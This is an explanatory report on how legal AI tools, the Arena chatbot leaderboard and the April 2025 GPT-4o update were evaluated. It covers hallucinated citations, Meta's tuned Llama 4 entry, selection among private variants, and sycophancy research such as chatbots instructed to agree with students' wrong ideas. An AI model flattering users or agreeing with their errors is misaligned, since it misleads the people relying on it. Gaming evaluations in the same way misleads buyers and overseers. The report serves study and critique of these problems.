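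LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that the company's method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". That method, retrieval-augmented generation, searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The model can then work from the text of real cases instead of relying on its training, but it can still misread those cases, and the search can return the wrong ones.

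In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before running nearly all of them. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Seventy concerned a particular jurisdiction or a recent change in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 rested on a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48 answers.

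They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The last column below excludes incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
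| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

As with the sepsis alerts, one figure is not enough to judge a product. Ask Practical Law AI appears to match Lexis+ AI, with a hallucination rate of 17%, but mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which answered without a legal database.

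Some of the errors were basic. Westlaw's tool produced an answer saying that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which a state court cannot do. When the researchers asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI returned a real case by another judge.

Westlaw's answers were also the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more chances to include a mistake. If every word carried the same risk, lengthening the Lexis answers to 350 words would raise their hallucination rate from 21% to about 31%. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

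The researchers made the questions hard on purpose and did not offer their hallucination rates as estimates for everyday use. A lawyer with simpler questions might see far fewer errors. But a rate of 17% on realistic questions refutes a general claim that a tool avoids hallucinations.

### Access to Westlaw, and the reply from LexisNexis

Thomson Reuters turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's AI tool, so the only Thomson Reuters product in the first version of the study was Ask Practical Law AI. It was a poor substitute because it searches articles by the company's own lawyers instead of case law. The company granted access after the first results came out. The researchers ran their questions on the Westlaw tool between 23 and 27 May 2024, and it had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

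LexisNexis replied on 1 June with a page titled *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024). The company objected mainly that it had never promised perfection, only that all *linked* citations would be free of hallucinations. Read narrowly, that means each link leads to a real document, as it did in the answer about Judge Wilgarten. A lawyer can check this with one click, but checking whether the case supports the claim requires reading it, and possibly later cases that overruled it. The promise therefore covered the part that buyers could most easily check.

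The company also pointed out that it had since released a second version with better retrieval. The researchers agreed that their results did not cover that version.

The same page advertised that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but left out Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate of 17%. It also left out the Westlaw results, which Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) had added two days earlier. Lexis+ AI was also accurate more often than the Westlaw tool, but by a smaller margin, 65% to 42%.

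These figures all describe products from the spring of 2024. For that reason, beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?*, which summarises a review of the study, advises reading the study with caution in 2026. The page also reports that in April 2026 a US appeals court, in *U.S. v. Farris*, found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. One brief shows that mistakes still reach the courts, but it does not show how common they are.

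### Who did the persuading

Both cases show how sellers present their products to buyers. Epic chose a definition of sepsis and put the resulting figure on a fact sheet. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters decided what to promise, and Thomson Reuters also decided who could test its product. None of this requires dishonesty. Epic's figure, for example, was correct under the company's own definition.

Neither case shows a model that learned to persuade. Epic's first model is a statistical formula that developers fitted to patient records, and it produces a number. Learned persuasion is harder to rule out for the legal tools, because Westlaw's appears to have run on GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained partly on human ratings, and that training may have made wrong answers sound more convincing. But Magesh and colleagues did not compare models before and after that kind of training. They also found little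 flattery. Agreeing with a user's mistake contributed to 6% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI, 3% from Ask Practical Law AI and none from Westlaw.

### Knowing the subject and measuring the tool

A doctor who can diagnose sepsis may still not know how often an alert system misses it. Missed cases produce no alert, so doctors have no prompt to count them. Experience with the system can also mislead, because a score that rises after the doctor orders antibiotics will seem to match the doctor's judgement. To find the error rate, somebody has to review all the patients, including those without an alert, and decide without using the score which of them had sepsis.

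Lawyers can at least check each answer they receive, but they are unlikely to check enough to compare tools reliably. Suppose a lawyer thoroughly checks 20 answers from each of two tools, one that hallucinates in 17% of its answers and another in 33%. The worse tool still has a 16% chance of doing at least as well as the better one. According to Stanford HAI, the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing "hard metrics", because checking the output took so much work.

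Hospitals can test a product more easily than law firms can because their records show who developed sepsis. They can follow Wheeler's advice to compare a vendor's predictions with known outcomes, if they have someone to do it. An editorial published with the 2021 study urged health systems to employ data scientists for this. Law firms have no such records, so Magesh and colleagues had to write or adapt most of their questions and read every answer.

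Judging a product takes knowledge of the field as well as statistical skill. Epic had data from 405,000 encounters and could calculate an area under the curve, but people who treat sepsis had to point out that a prediction is worth little if the doctor has already acted on the same suspicion.

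## Chatbot leaderboards decided by public votes

A company that cannot test chatbots itself can look up a public ranking. The best-known one comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, where anyone can compare answers from two AI models and vote for the better one. The voters are volunteers, and many ask about things they don't know, so they may be unable to tell whether the answer they prefer is right.

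### From votes to a score

A visitor types a question and receives answers from "Model A" and "Model B". They can continue the conversation for as long as they like before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank players of sports and games. On the 400-point scale familiar from chess:

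chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A model with a 50-point lead wins 57% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%.

Arena finds the scores that best fit the votes. If A has won 64 of its 100 contests with B, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or 100 points. If eight of the next ten voters prefer B, A has won 66 of 110 contests, and the gap shrinks to 400 × log₁₀(66/44), or 70 points. Arena solves for all the models at once, so it can use shared opponents to compare two models that have never met. The site originally used Elo, the chess rating system, but *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains that Bradley–Terry gives better statistical estimates.

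### Why buyers trust a high rank

Buyers have good reasons to treat the ranking as evidence of quality. The votes are blind, and visitors write their own questions, so a developer cannot simply train a model on a fixed list of answers. Chiang and colleagues also found that public votes agreed well with those of expert raters. TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* describes Arena as the de facto public leaderboard for the leading models and says it influences funding, product launches and publicity.

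Arena depends on the companies whose models it ranks. By June 2026, its paid evaluation service was earning revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business*. Arena therefore has a reason to please developers, but also to protect its reputation, since a rank that nobody believed would be worthless to them.

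A certifier also has to measure what matters to the buyer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) mentions a set of 33,000 Arena conversations that included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A small firm that wants a chatbot for tax questions should not assume that Arena's voters care about the same things it does.

### The two versions of Llama 4

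In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. A version of it was already second on the LMArena leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. That entry was a different version from the one Meta released. The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming* reports that it was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" and that Meta's fine print described it as "optimized for conversationality". On the leaderboard it wrote expressive answers full of emoji, and users soon noticed that the public version did not.

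Two days after the release, LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the entry to appeal to people, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and promised to test the public version. That version later ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews. Meta replied that it often tries out several variants, and that the original entry was one it had optimised for chat.

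Meta had labelled the entry as experimental, so it had not lied. But because of how Meta presented Llama 4, a buyer who looked it up would have found the rank of a product they could not get. A vendor might similarly demonstrate an AI scribe on a better model than its customers will receive.

The fall in rank shows that voters liked the experimental version much more than the public one. It does not show which version gave more correct answers, because both ranks come from votes. It also does not show how Meta had optimised the experimental version. Meta might have trained it further on people's ratings, given it different instructions, or picked it from many candidates.

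### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models, and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before the release, which gave it many candidates to choose from. Google had tested 10 in the first three months of the year. Developers saw the scores of these anonymous entries, but LMArena published scores only for the models they released. The researchers disclose that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on the leaderboard.

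Choosing the best score helps even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer enters several copies of the same model. Each score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, and against evenly matched opponents its typical error (the standard deviation) is about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes. That comes to 11 points for 1,000 votes and 6 points for 3,000. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will on average exceed the model's true score by this much:

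| Copies entered | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

A gain of 22 points raises a model's win rate against an equally rated model from 50% to only 53%, but it can move the model up several places where scores are close together. When Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

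LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error of these two scores overlap. They do, and two identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But this supports the researchers' point, since a developer who can discard the lower score benefits from this kind of noise.

LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had also run a simulation, and they report a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one part of their paper and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. LMArena replied that such figures depend on how widely the researchers chose to spread the scores. Its own estimate was 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The gain also shrinks as new votes come in. If the best of 27 copies, chosen after 1,000 votes each, then receives 3,000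 more votes, averaging all 4,000 cuts its advantage from 22 points to between 5 and 6.

In practice, though, variants differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger model that were both finalists for release. One scored 1,059 and the other 1,097, with nine models in between. To the extent that voters really prefer one version, its lead will remain as more votes come in. LMArena considers this a benefit, because it thinks a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

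That is true if people vote for the better answers. If a variant wins because it is chattier, the developer has selected for popularity, and further votes will only confirm that people like chatty answers. Showing that this happened with Llama 4 would require the scores of the 27 variants and an independent test of their answers. Singh and colleagues did not have those scores, so they showed that Meta had the opportunity but not how Meta used it.

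The researchers also accused LMArena of offering private tests to a few favoured developers under an unstated policy, and they found no private entries from academic labs. LMArena replied that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it had helped Cohere itself test nine such models since January 2025. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the existing one had not made this clear.

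### Who gets the conversations

Each contest also gives the developer a question from a real user. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of this data, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received 30%. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of the contests, compared with at most 3% for models from Reka, a small startup. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

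LMArena also complained that the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8% when it was 40.9%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. The paper gives about 9% for fully open-source models alone and 39% when open-weight models are included.

Having last month's questions helps a developer prepare for next month's, because some questions recur. In a sample Cohere received, 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate how much such data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only how much of the training material came from Arena.

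| Share of training material from Arena | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-style questions | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The share of wins doubled while the exam score fell slightly. This resembles the evidence that would prove a model was trained on approval, but it differs in three ways. An AI model, GPT-4o, picked the winners, and LMArena objected that its choices are weak evidence of how people vote. The trained model learned by imitating example answers and was not rewarded for winning. Its answers to Arena-style questions may really have improved, in ways that a multiple-choice exam would not measure.

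Training a model on users' approval can make it please people more than picking the best of 27 variants would. A developer that picks a variant gets only what that variant already does, while training can change the model over thousands of small steps. OpenAI trained on ChatGPT users' ratings in this way that same spring.

### Length, formatting and emoji

Either method will favour long or attractively formatted answers if voters do. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control, which adds terms to the Bradley–Terry calculation for differences in length and in the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The length term is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their total, so 520 tokens against 500 counts as 0.02, while 40 against 20 counts as 0.33. The calculation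 then estimates how much each feature affects votes overall and removes that effect from every model's score.

Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later applied the same method to emoji and tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick was among the models that fell after Arena corrected for tone.

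Style control can correct too much or too little. A longer answer may contain a useful explanation, and the correction then takes away credit the model deserved. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and hope to run randomised trials to measure the effect of length and formatting. The method also misses any feature that nobody has thought to count, such as a confident tone in a wrong answer. Style affects votes differently on Arena's leaderboard for search tools, so Arena switched style control off by default there in August 2025.

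*Style Over Substance* (2025) tested more directly whether evaluators notice mistakes, and found that they rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Scoring accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges noticeably better at assessing it, but did not significantly improve crowd workers' ratings. Perhaps the workers could not spot the errors, in which case no statistical correction to their votes would help.

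### Lawyers and longer answers

Experts might not prefer an answer just because it is longer. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recruited 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience, 11 of them from two large American firms and the rest through a data company. The lawyers judged answers to 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers and was told to make its analysis "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in depth, precision and four other respects.

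When lawyers compared two answers, they preferred the one from the higher level 67% of the time, but that answer was also longer in 99% of the comparisons. The researchers therefore asked 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 pairs again with the lengths reversed. They kept each excellent answer and had the model write a new, longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the weaker one had 1,000, the new version had about 3,000.

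The excellent answers won 70.3% of these comparisons the first time, but only 43.7% when the competing answers were longer. Because there were only 12 lawyers, this is better evidence that they stopped preferring the excellent answers than that they came to prefer the longer ones.

The researchers divided the original advantage of 20.3 percentage points by assuming that extra length helps an answer as much as brevity hurts it. On that assumption, length accounted for 13.3 points, or about two-thirds, and everything else for 7.0 points. They caution that this does not isolate a bias towards length. The longer versions may have contained more useful analysis, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer them. "Excellent" also refers to the instructions the model received, not to an independent measure of the result.

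In the original comparisons, the lawyers were no more likely to choose the longer answer when the difference in length was large than when it was small, which a simple preference for length would not easily explain. They may have assumed that the longer answer was more thorough, however much longer it was. The median comparison took them under two minutes, which is little time to check two pieces of legal analysis. Lawyers this rushed can also be non-expert evaluators, because they lack the time to use what they know.

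### The rules in late 2026

Arena has closed the gap in its rules that Llama 4 exposed. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a model's score "preliminary" if it first tested the model anonymously, and the label stays until enough fresh votes come in. This is stricter than its original proposal, which applied only when more than 10 models had been in testing at once. Waiting for fresh votes corrects for the part of the gain that comes from noise, but a variant that voters really prefer will keep its lead.

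Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists several other changes:

- In July 2025, Arena improved its method of weighting contests, which gives more weight to pairings that appear rarely so that frequent ones do not skew the scores.
- In September 2025, it began to discard votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.
- In November 2025, it added a leaderboard based on the most expert-level 5.5% of questions, as well as separate ones for fields such as law and medicine. People who ask expert questions are probably better judges of the answers, but the lawyers' votes suggest that they may still favour length.
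- In May 2026, it corrected for two biases in a new type of contest that starts from an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the chat.
- In June 2026, it launched a ranking of AI agents that also uses signs of how the work went, such as whether users downloaded the resulting files. An index of failures followed in October, covering problems such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task.

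Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish a score for every private variant and to set a strict limit on their number, such as three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and release the one they prefer. Arena also still gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models, including through training.

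## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained that it praised almost anything they typed. When one of them jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and then publicly attributed the problem partly to training the model on users' approval. Nobody has shown that the experimental version of Llama 4 was trained this way.

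In its short first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. The blogger Willison found that account "relatively thin" and welcomed OpenAI's much longer second one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company trains and tests its updates.

### A new reward from users

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each answer on several rewards, such as whether it is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each reward shapes how the model behaves. The April update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had a sensible reason to add this reward, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened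 its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A reward can lose influence without changing at all. Suppose a user shows ChatGPT a bad business plan. A candid answer scores 8 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. The total is a weighted average of the two. In the idealised training that Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse mathematically, the odds of one answer over another are multiplied by *e* to the power of *β* times the difference in their rewards, where *β* is how hard the training pushes. If the model flattered 20% of the time before this stage, it ends up flattering this often:

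| Weight on user approval | Total for candid answer | Total for flattering answer | Flattery after weak training (*β* = 1) | Flattery after strong training (*β* = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 | 27% | 45% |
| 50% | 6.5 | 7.5 | 40% | 83% |

The numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its reward weights. The main reward favours candour by 2 points in every row, but it counts for less as weight moves to approval. A change that moves 20% of the weight to approval leaves the model flattering less than it did at the start. Two such changes together make it flatter more, and harder training then increases the flattery instead of reducing it. This may explain why each change looked beneficial when tested alone, as OpenAI reported.

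Real reward models sometimes score flattery higher than correction. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user stated a false belief, generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

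### The checks it passed

OpenAI tested the update on mathematics, coding, chat and safety, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured sycophancy, although the company's rules for model behaviour discouraged it. Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Among these, users preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI therefore used approval both to train the update and to select it. The A/B test was a poor check on the model because flattery would raise its score in the test as well as in training.

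The expert testers came closest to catching the problem. OpenAI wrote that some of them thought the model "felt" slightly off, but were more concerned about tone and style and had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. By either account, managers had to weigh a few experts' impressions against good test results and happy users. They launched the update, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

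OpenAI's evidence that the thumbs ratings caused the problem is still incomplete. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of the same model trained with and without the new reward. Experiments with simulated users can make such a comparison. OpenAI also did not publish a measure of how much worse the answers had become.

### Withdrawal and new rules

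By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night, to reduce the flattery quickly, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version, which dated from late March, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among those updates. They also report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. The crises happened over months and across several versions, so they are not evidence about an update that lasted only a few days.

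OpenAI then changed its review process:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch, even if the A/B test looks good and the only evidence is testers' impressions.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the standard checks.
- Volunteers may try some updates before launch and give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces small updates too, along with their known limitations.

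The first rule matters most because under it, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. The volunteers may help less because they could enjoy the flattery as much as the A/B test users did.

The rules also don't remove the commercial pressure. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

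### What raters reward

Researchers had warned about approval ratings well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, though they also favored truthful answers. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

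The researchers then collected 266 misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive answer that agreed with the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored agreement higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction higher than agreement, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who could not look anything up, also generally chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts with the help of a reward model. In actual training, only some forms of sycophancy increased.

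Such findings are hard to interpret because users are often right, and agreeing with them is then the correct answer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates valid claims from invalid ones in three collections of human comparisons. The table shows, in percentage points, how often people preferred the more validating answer minus how often they preferred the less validating one.

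| Who compared the answers | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers, judging as if they had written the request (HH-RLHF) | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Visitors to Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three collections, the two answers were most often equally validating. The overall preference for validation was small, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. But Arena's visitors clearly preferred validation when their moral claims were wrong.

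This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that ratings reward sycophancy most when the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Someone with a mistaken belief will tend to give a correction a low rating, while an independent rater may not share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues have not tested this, and the three collections differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, ChatGPT's thumbs ratings are particularly risky to use as a reward, because users rate the answers to their own questions.

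### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how people rate flattery about their own behaviour. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it over eight rounds with a chatbot, which took their side in half the cases and did not in the other half. In the other two experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma where Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, then read a single reply.

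People rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, the difference was about half a point on a seven-point scale. People also had more trust in the sycophantic chatbot's competence and honesty, and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Its advice made them more certain that they were in the right, by 25% in the live chats, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Even a half-point difference in ratings could matter, because a reward based on them would push the model towards sycophancy in every similar conversation.

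The comparison used only approving and disapproving chatbots because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people rating a chatbot lower for criticising them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a separate experiment in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. Of these, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They mostly said that it understood them best or was easy to talk to, and were no more likely than people who chose another AI to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. So some people choose a flattering AI because they like its company, not because they mistake flattery for expertise.

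### Twenty-four novices and two chatbots

Programming is a clearer test of whether flattery hides a worse product, because a program's performance can be measured. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, recruited 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student had to repair two small programs, one predicting income and the other wine quality, in which the researchers had planted four errors. They had 10 to 15 minutes for each program and used a different chatbot for each.

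Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, written by another model that had access to the solutions. The researchers instructed one chatbot to be sycophantic and gave the other no further instructions. If a student suggested a wrong cause, the sycophantic chatbot might call the idea well-founded, while the other might praise the idea and then correct it. The sycophancy consisted of agreeing with students rather than praising them extravagantly. The two chatbots did not differ significantly in accuracy on questions without a misconception.

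| | High-sycophancy chatbot | Low-sycophancy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 5% | 49% |
| Time spent relying on unhelpful advice | 47% | 3% |
| Wrong beliefs about the task | no significant improvement | improved |

In the first row, 0% is the broken program's performance and 100% is the repaired program's. With the high-sycophancy chatbot, the students' average gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They had asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on both about equally, so the difference came from the chatbots' answers. One student spent several rounds trying to run code the chatbot had given them for an irrelevant fix, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

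The effect on beliefs was narrower than the effect on performance. Before and after each session, students rated their confidence in 12 statements about the program. The low-sycophancy chatbot made them more confident in true statements and less confident in false ones, but it did not significantly change how many of the statements they got right. The sycophancy affected frequent AI users less.

Students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. But they gave the low-sycophancy chatbot significantly higher marks on three of the eight questions, which asked about alternative ideas, engagement and how much the program had improved. The ratings therefore slightly reflected the difference in quality, but not on the questions a company would probably ask first.

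In interviews, 12 of the 24 said they had noticed no difference between the chatbots. Five more had noticed one but attributed it to things like tone, formatting or depth of explanation. These 17 are the 71% who missed the sycophancy. Some students thought the difference arose because they had asked the second chatbot better questions.

With 24 people, the true share who would miss it could plausibly be anywhere from about 51% to 85%. Similar ratings from so few people also don't prove that the chatbots seemed equally good. The contrast was stronger than in ordinary use, because the researchers encouraged students to state their guesses, which gave the chatbot more mistakes to agree with, and the list of misconceptions made the other chatbot unusually good at correcting them. Most importantly, the chatbot was sycophantic because it was instructed to be, so the experiment shows what flattery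 can do to novices but does not show that training on approval produces flattery.

### Which flattery gets noticed

Users noticed the April update within a day or two. By 1 May, Altman had acknowledged that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*). Yet most of the students did not notice that a chatbot was leading them to fail at their task.

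The April flattery was easier to notice than the sycophancy the students encountered because it was in the wording. Anyone can tell that a soggy cereal cafe does not deserve praise, and regular users could compare the new version with the previous week's and discuss the change online. The students used each chatbot for about 15 minutes, both chatbots were friendly, and nobody told the students to look for a difference. To notice the sycophancy, they had to know that their own idea was wrong.

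*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 3,600 Reddit posts and their comments from the second half of 2025. Some people spotted sycophancy from stock phrases of praise. Others used what they already knew. For example, one founder pitched deliberately weak business ideas to ChatGPT, and it supported all of them. Others compared its answers with those of another AI or a book, or noticed that it reversed itself when they rephrased a question. Only the first method works without extra knowledge or effort. The posts come from people who had noticed something, so they cannot show how many had not.

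People are much better at recognizing sycophancy when they are asked to look for it. In an experiment for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants had a personal or moral conversation with a chatbot, then filled in a questionnaire about its sycophancy. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen high-sycophancy chatbot would be rated more sycophantic than a randomly chosen low-sycophancy one about 95% of the time. Without such a prompt, people can even mistake agreement for fairness. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "honest".

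Complaints therefore protect users better against gushing praise than against quiet agreement. The small firm with the tax chatbot would soon tire of being told its questions were brilliant, but it might never learn that the chatbot had agreed to a deduction the law does not allow. A developer who responds only to complaints could remove the praise but leave the chatbot agreeing with users when they are wrong.

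### Sycophancy scores in 2026

Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, mostly from GPT-4o's generation, and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of their training. These are the averages for the three:

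| Test | After pre-training on text | After imitating example answers | After training on preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validates the user, avoids direct advice or accepts the user's premise | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

The biggest increase, shown in the last row, came when the models learned to imitate example answers, before any training on preferences. Training on preferences raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that a model can become sycophantic without a reward for approval, so removing that reward would not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

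It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's update. The three models learned from fixed collections of compared answers, not from a reward based on users rating their own conversations. GPT-4o had also been through the earlier stages long before April 2025, and users complained about a change between versions. The most likely explanation is that the new reward added to a tendency the model already had.

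Replacing human judges with AI does not necessarily remove that tendency. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using AI judges told to emphasise values such as supportiveness and empathy, chosen because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges were told to play them down.

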